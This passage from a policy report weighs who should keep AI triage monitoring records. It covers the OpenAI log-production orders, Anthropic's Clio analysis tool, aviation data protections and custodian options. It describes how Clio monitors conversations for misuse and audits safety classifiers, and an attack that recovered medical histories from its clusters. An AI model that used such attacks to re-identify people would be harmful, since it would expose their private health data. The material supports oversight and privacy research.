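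Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample instead, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court reasoned that even conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could bear on whether OpenAI's use of those articles was fair. It found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the logs were enough to protect users, and that it didn't have to choose the least intrusive method. The article adds that when one side controls the search tool, the other can't check that the results are complete. The same problem arises when a host selects the cases for its own audit.

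In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. In the order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Wang also told both sides to agree on how to remove identifying details. The new sets brought the total to 108 million logs, close to the 120 million that OpenAI had bargained down, which largely undid the protection that the smaller sample had given users.

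Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, puts the first sample of 20 million logs at 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's total. If that figure is right and the sample was random, a user with 500 eligible conversations had about a 92 per cent chance of having at least one included. The 0.5 per cent figure is uncertain because it implies a total of 4 billion logs, while Lee and National Law Review both write of tens of billions.

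Ownership seems to have played little part in the outcome. It mattered more that OpenAI had the logs and that they were relevant. A French report, *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*, says Stein noted that OpenAI legally owns the logs, but National Law Review mentions only that nobody questioned OpenAI's right to keep them. Pearl Cohen, another law firm, quotes Stein as saying that users "voluntarily disclosed" the conversations to OpenAI, which made their privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded. This reasoning fits the hospital's patient badly, because he told a nurse about his chest pain and may not know that a host exists.

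OpenAI says it complied with the January order and used access controls to stop the newspaper from copying or printing irrelevant material. It still calls the order an invasion of its users' privacy, and it has an obvious interest in that view. It also says that Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in litigation.

Deleting logs carries a legal risk too. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs and had concealed for two years that it had tools to search them. A host that deletes logs on schedule may have to defend the schedule in court, so the hospital should ask for prompt notice of any legal order that covers its records.

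### How Clio studies conversations without showing them

Some uses of monitoring data don't require anybody to read the raw log. Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, looks for patterns across large numbers of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
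2. Software converts the answers to one question into numbers that represent their meaning, then groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each cluster.
4. Software arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones.
5. An analyst explores the result on a map and can colour it by, for example, how often Claude refused.

Four measures protect privacy. The model in the first step has instructions to leave out private details, and so does the model that writes the summaries. Software discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, another model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

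To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. But artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, and the test measured only sorting by topic, which is easier than recognising harm. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters.

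A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, the hospital could process a year of triage cases for about $36, and the host with a million cases a day would pay about $180,000 a year.

Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that checking conversations one at a time would miss. Many accounts were asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a network that was producing spam, and Anthropic banned it. Anthropic also used Clio to check its other monitors. Its safety classifiers had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, but had flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

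For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off two of the four privacy measures, the minimum cluster size and the final check. It can also trace the results back to individual accounts, which it has to do to ban them. A few authorised staff can see these results. So when a host tells a hospital it uses a privacy-preserving tool, the hospital needs to ask which version runs on its data.

Clio is also poorly suited to detecting the rare failures that matter most in triage. Its minimum cluster size is 50, so it would discard the ten failures among the host's million daily cases even if it grouped them perfectly. It analyzes only conversations, so it can't detect that a patient collapsed.

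### Outside researchers and an attack on Clio

In 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group wrote its own questions for a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. None of the conversations came from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers and gave the groups only clusters and counts.

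The researchers could publish results inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out information that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. It redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters in each study, and dropped one question from the Oxford study because the question's wording had probably produced misleading clusters.

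Such errors are hard to find because nobody reads the underlying conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic warns in particular against asking a model to name a problem in every conversation, because it will name one even when nothing went wrong. For example, a hospital that asked a grader "What did the assistant get wrong?" would get 200 reported faults a day.

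Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the clusters. The team couldn't identify anybody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), an independent study, was much less reassuring. Its attack on a local copy of Clio recovered the medical history in up to 65 per cent of artificial medical chats, with almost no false identifications. Anthropic considers this type of attack possible but too difficult in practice to be a serious risk. It points out that it samples randomly from very heavy traffic, publishes the dates of a study only afterwards and has staff review every cluster. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends on the attack being impractical, and that wider access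 gives more people a reason to try it.

The disagreement is partly about standards. Some methods guarantee a mathematical limit on how much the published results can reveal about any one person. Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees were hard to apply to written summaries, so they relied on testing, which can only cover the attacks that testers think of. Testing may be enough for statistics about hairstyle advice, but a stricter standard seems reasonable for a hospital's patients, whose age and symptoms a neighbour may already know. The hospital could publish only counts, which are much easier to protect mathematically than text.

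### How airlines protect pilots

Aviation has long experience with data that can prevent accidents but also get individuals into trouble. Many airlines record hundreds of measurements on every flight and use software to look for events such as an approach that was too fast, so pilots have reason to worry about who sees the results. This monitoring is compulsory in Europe for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes and voluntary in the United States, where it is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA).

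The airline holds the raw data. Under guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a "gatekeeper" controls the information that links a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper is normally a member of the pilots' union. If analysts want to know why a landing approach was so fast, the gatekeeper can ask the pilots without identifying them to managers. The airline gives the FAA aggregate data, which shows trends across many flights.

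Section 13.401 of the US aviation regulations, which dates from 2001, bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. But the FAA may withdraw its approval if the airline fails to make corrections that the data shows are necessary.

Hospital staff are in a similar position to the pilots. The triage log records which nurses followed bad suggestions and which overruled good ones. If managers use it for discipline, nurses may decide that agreeing with the assistant is always safer for them, and the hospital would lose one of its main checks on the software. To avoid this, the hospital could appoint a gatekeeper whom the nurses trust and promise not to punish honest mistakes that monitoring reveals.

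It is much less clear whether hosts deserve the same protection. A promise not to use their monitoring data against them might persuade them to share more of it. But a host could report a fault it already knew about to the programme and then claim immunity. The aviation rule partly addresses this, since it protects the data but leaves the FAA free to act on other evidence. An AI regulator that copied the rule would need the exception for deliberate acts, the power to withdraw approval and enough technical staff to notice when a host isn't fixing its faults. It should also preserve patients' right to sue.

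### Who should keep the records?

The hospital, the host or an independent trustee could keep the main copy of the monitoring data. Each arrangement solves a different problem.

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It has the patients' outcomes, and its staff may already read their records | It could hide its own mistakes, and it sees too few cases to find rare faults |
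| Host | It can compare many customers and knows when the model changed | It judges its own service and lacks the outcomes |
| Independent trustee | It can combine both kinds of data, and neither side controls it | Somebody has to pay for it, appoint it and secure a large new store of medical data |

The hospital is the best default custodian of the raw log. Medical details stay with the people who treat the patient, and the host can't hand over records it doesn't have. The ChatGPT preservation order didn't cover zero-retention customers' data because the host hadn't kept it. The auditor can hold the log's daily hash to help detect whether the hospital has altered a record.

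The case for a trustee depends on pooling data from many hospitals. A 1-in-100,000 fault might occur less than once a year at one hospital but would occur about 73 times a year across 100 such hospitals, often enough for somebody to notice what the cases have in common. US airlines have had a similar arrangement since 2007, when they began pooling safety data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. The nonprofit MITRE runs the analysis, and the programme's rules bar the use of the data for enforcement. An airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry without seeing a named competitor's records.

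A trustee for triage data could work without the full logs. Each hospital might send only the model version, the patient's age group, the main symptom, the suggestion and the outcome. The host would add the dates of changes to its filters and settings. If one combination stood out, the trustee could ask the hospitals concerned to examine their own logs. Stein and colleagues give the example of payment companies that send aggregate figures to the UK's statistics office. They also mention letting people donate their own AI conversations, which avoids some privacy problems but attracts an unrepresentative group.

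The trustee's independence would need the same scrutiny as an auditor's, especially if hosts paid the trustee and could replace it. Hospitals shouldn't control the trustee alone either, because they have their own interests. A court could still order a trustee to produce records. If a trustee had held ChatGPT's logs, the publishers could have asked the court for such an order, and only the fields the trustee had never collected would have been certain to stay private.
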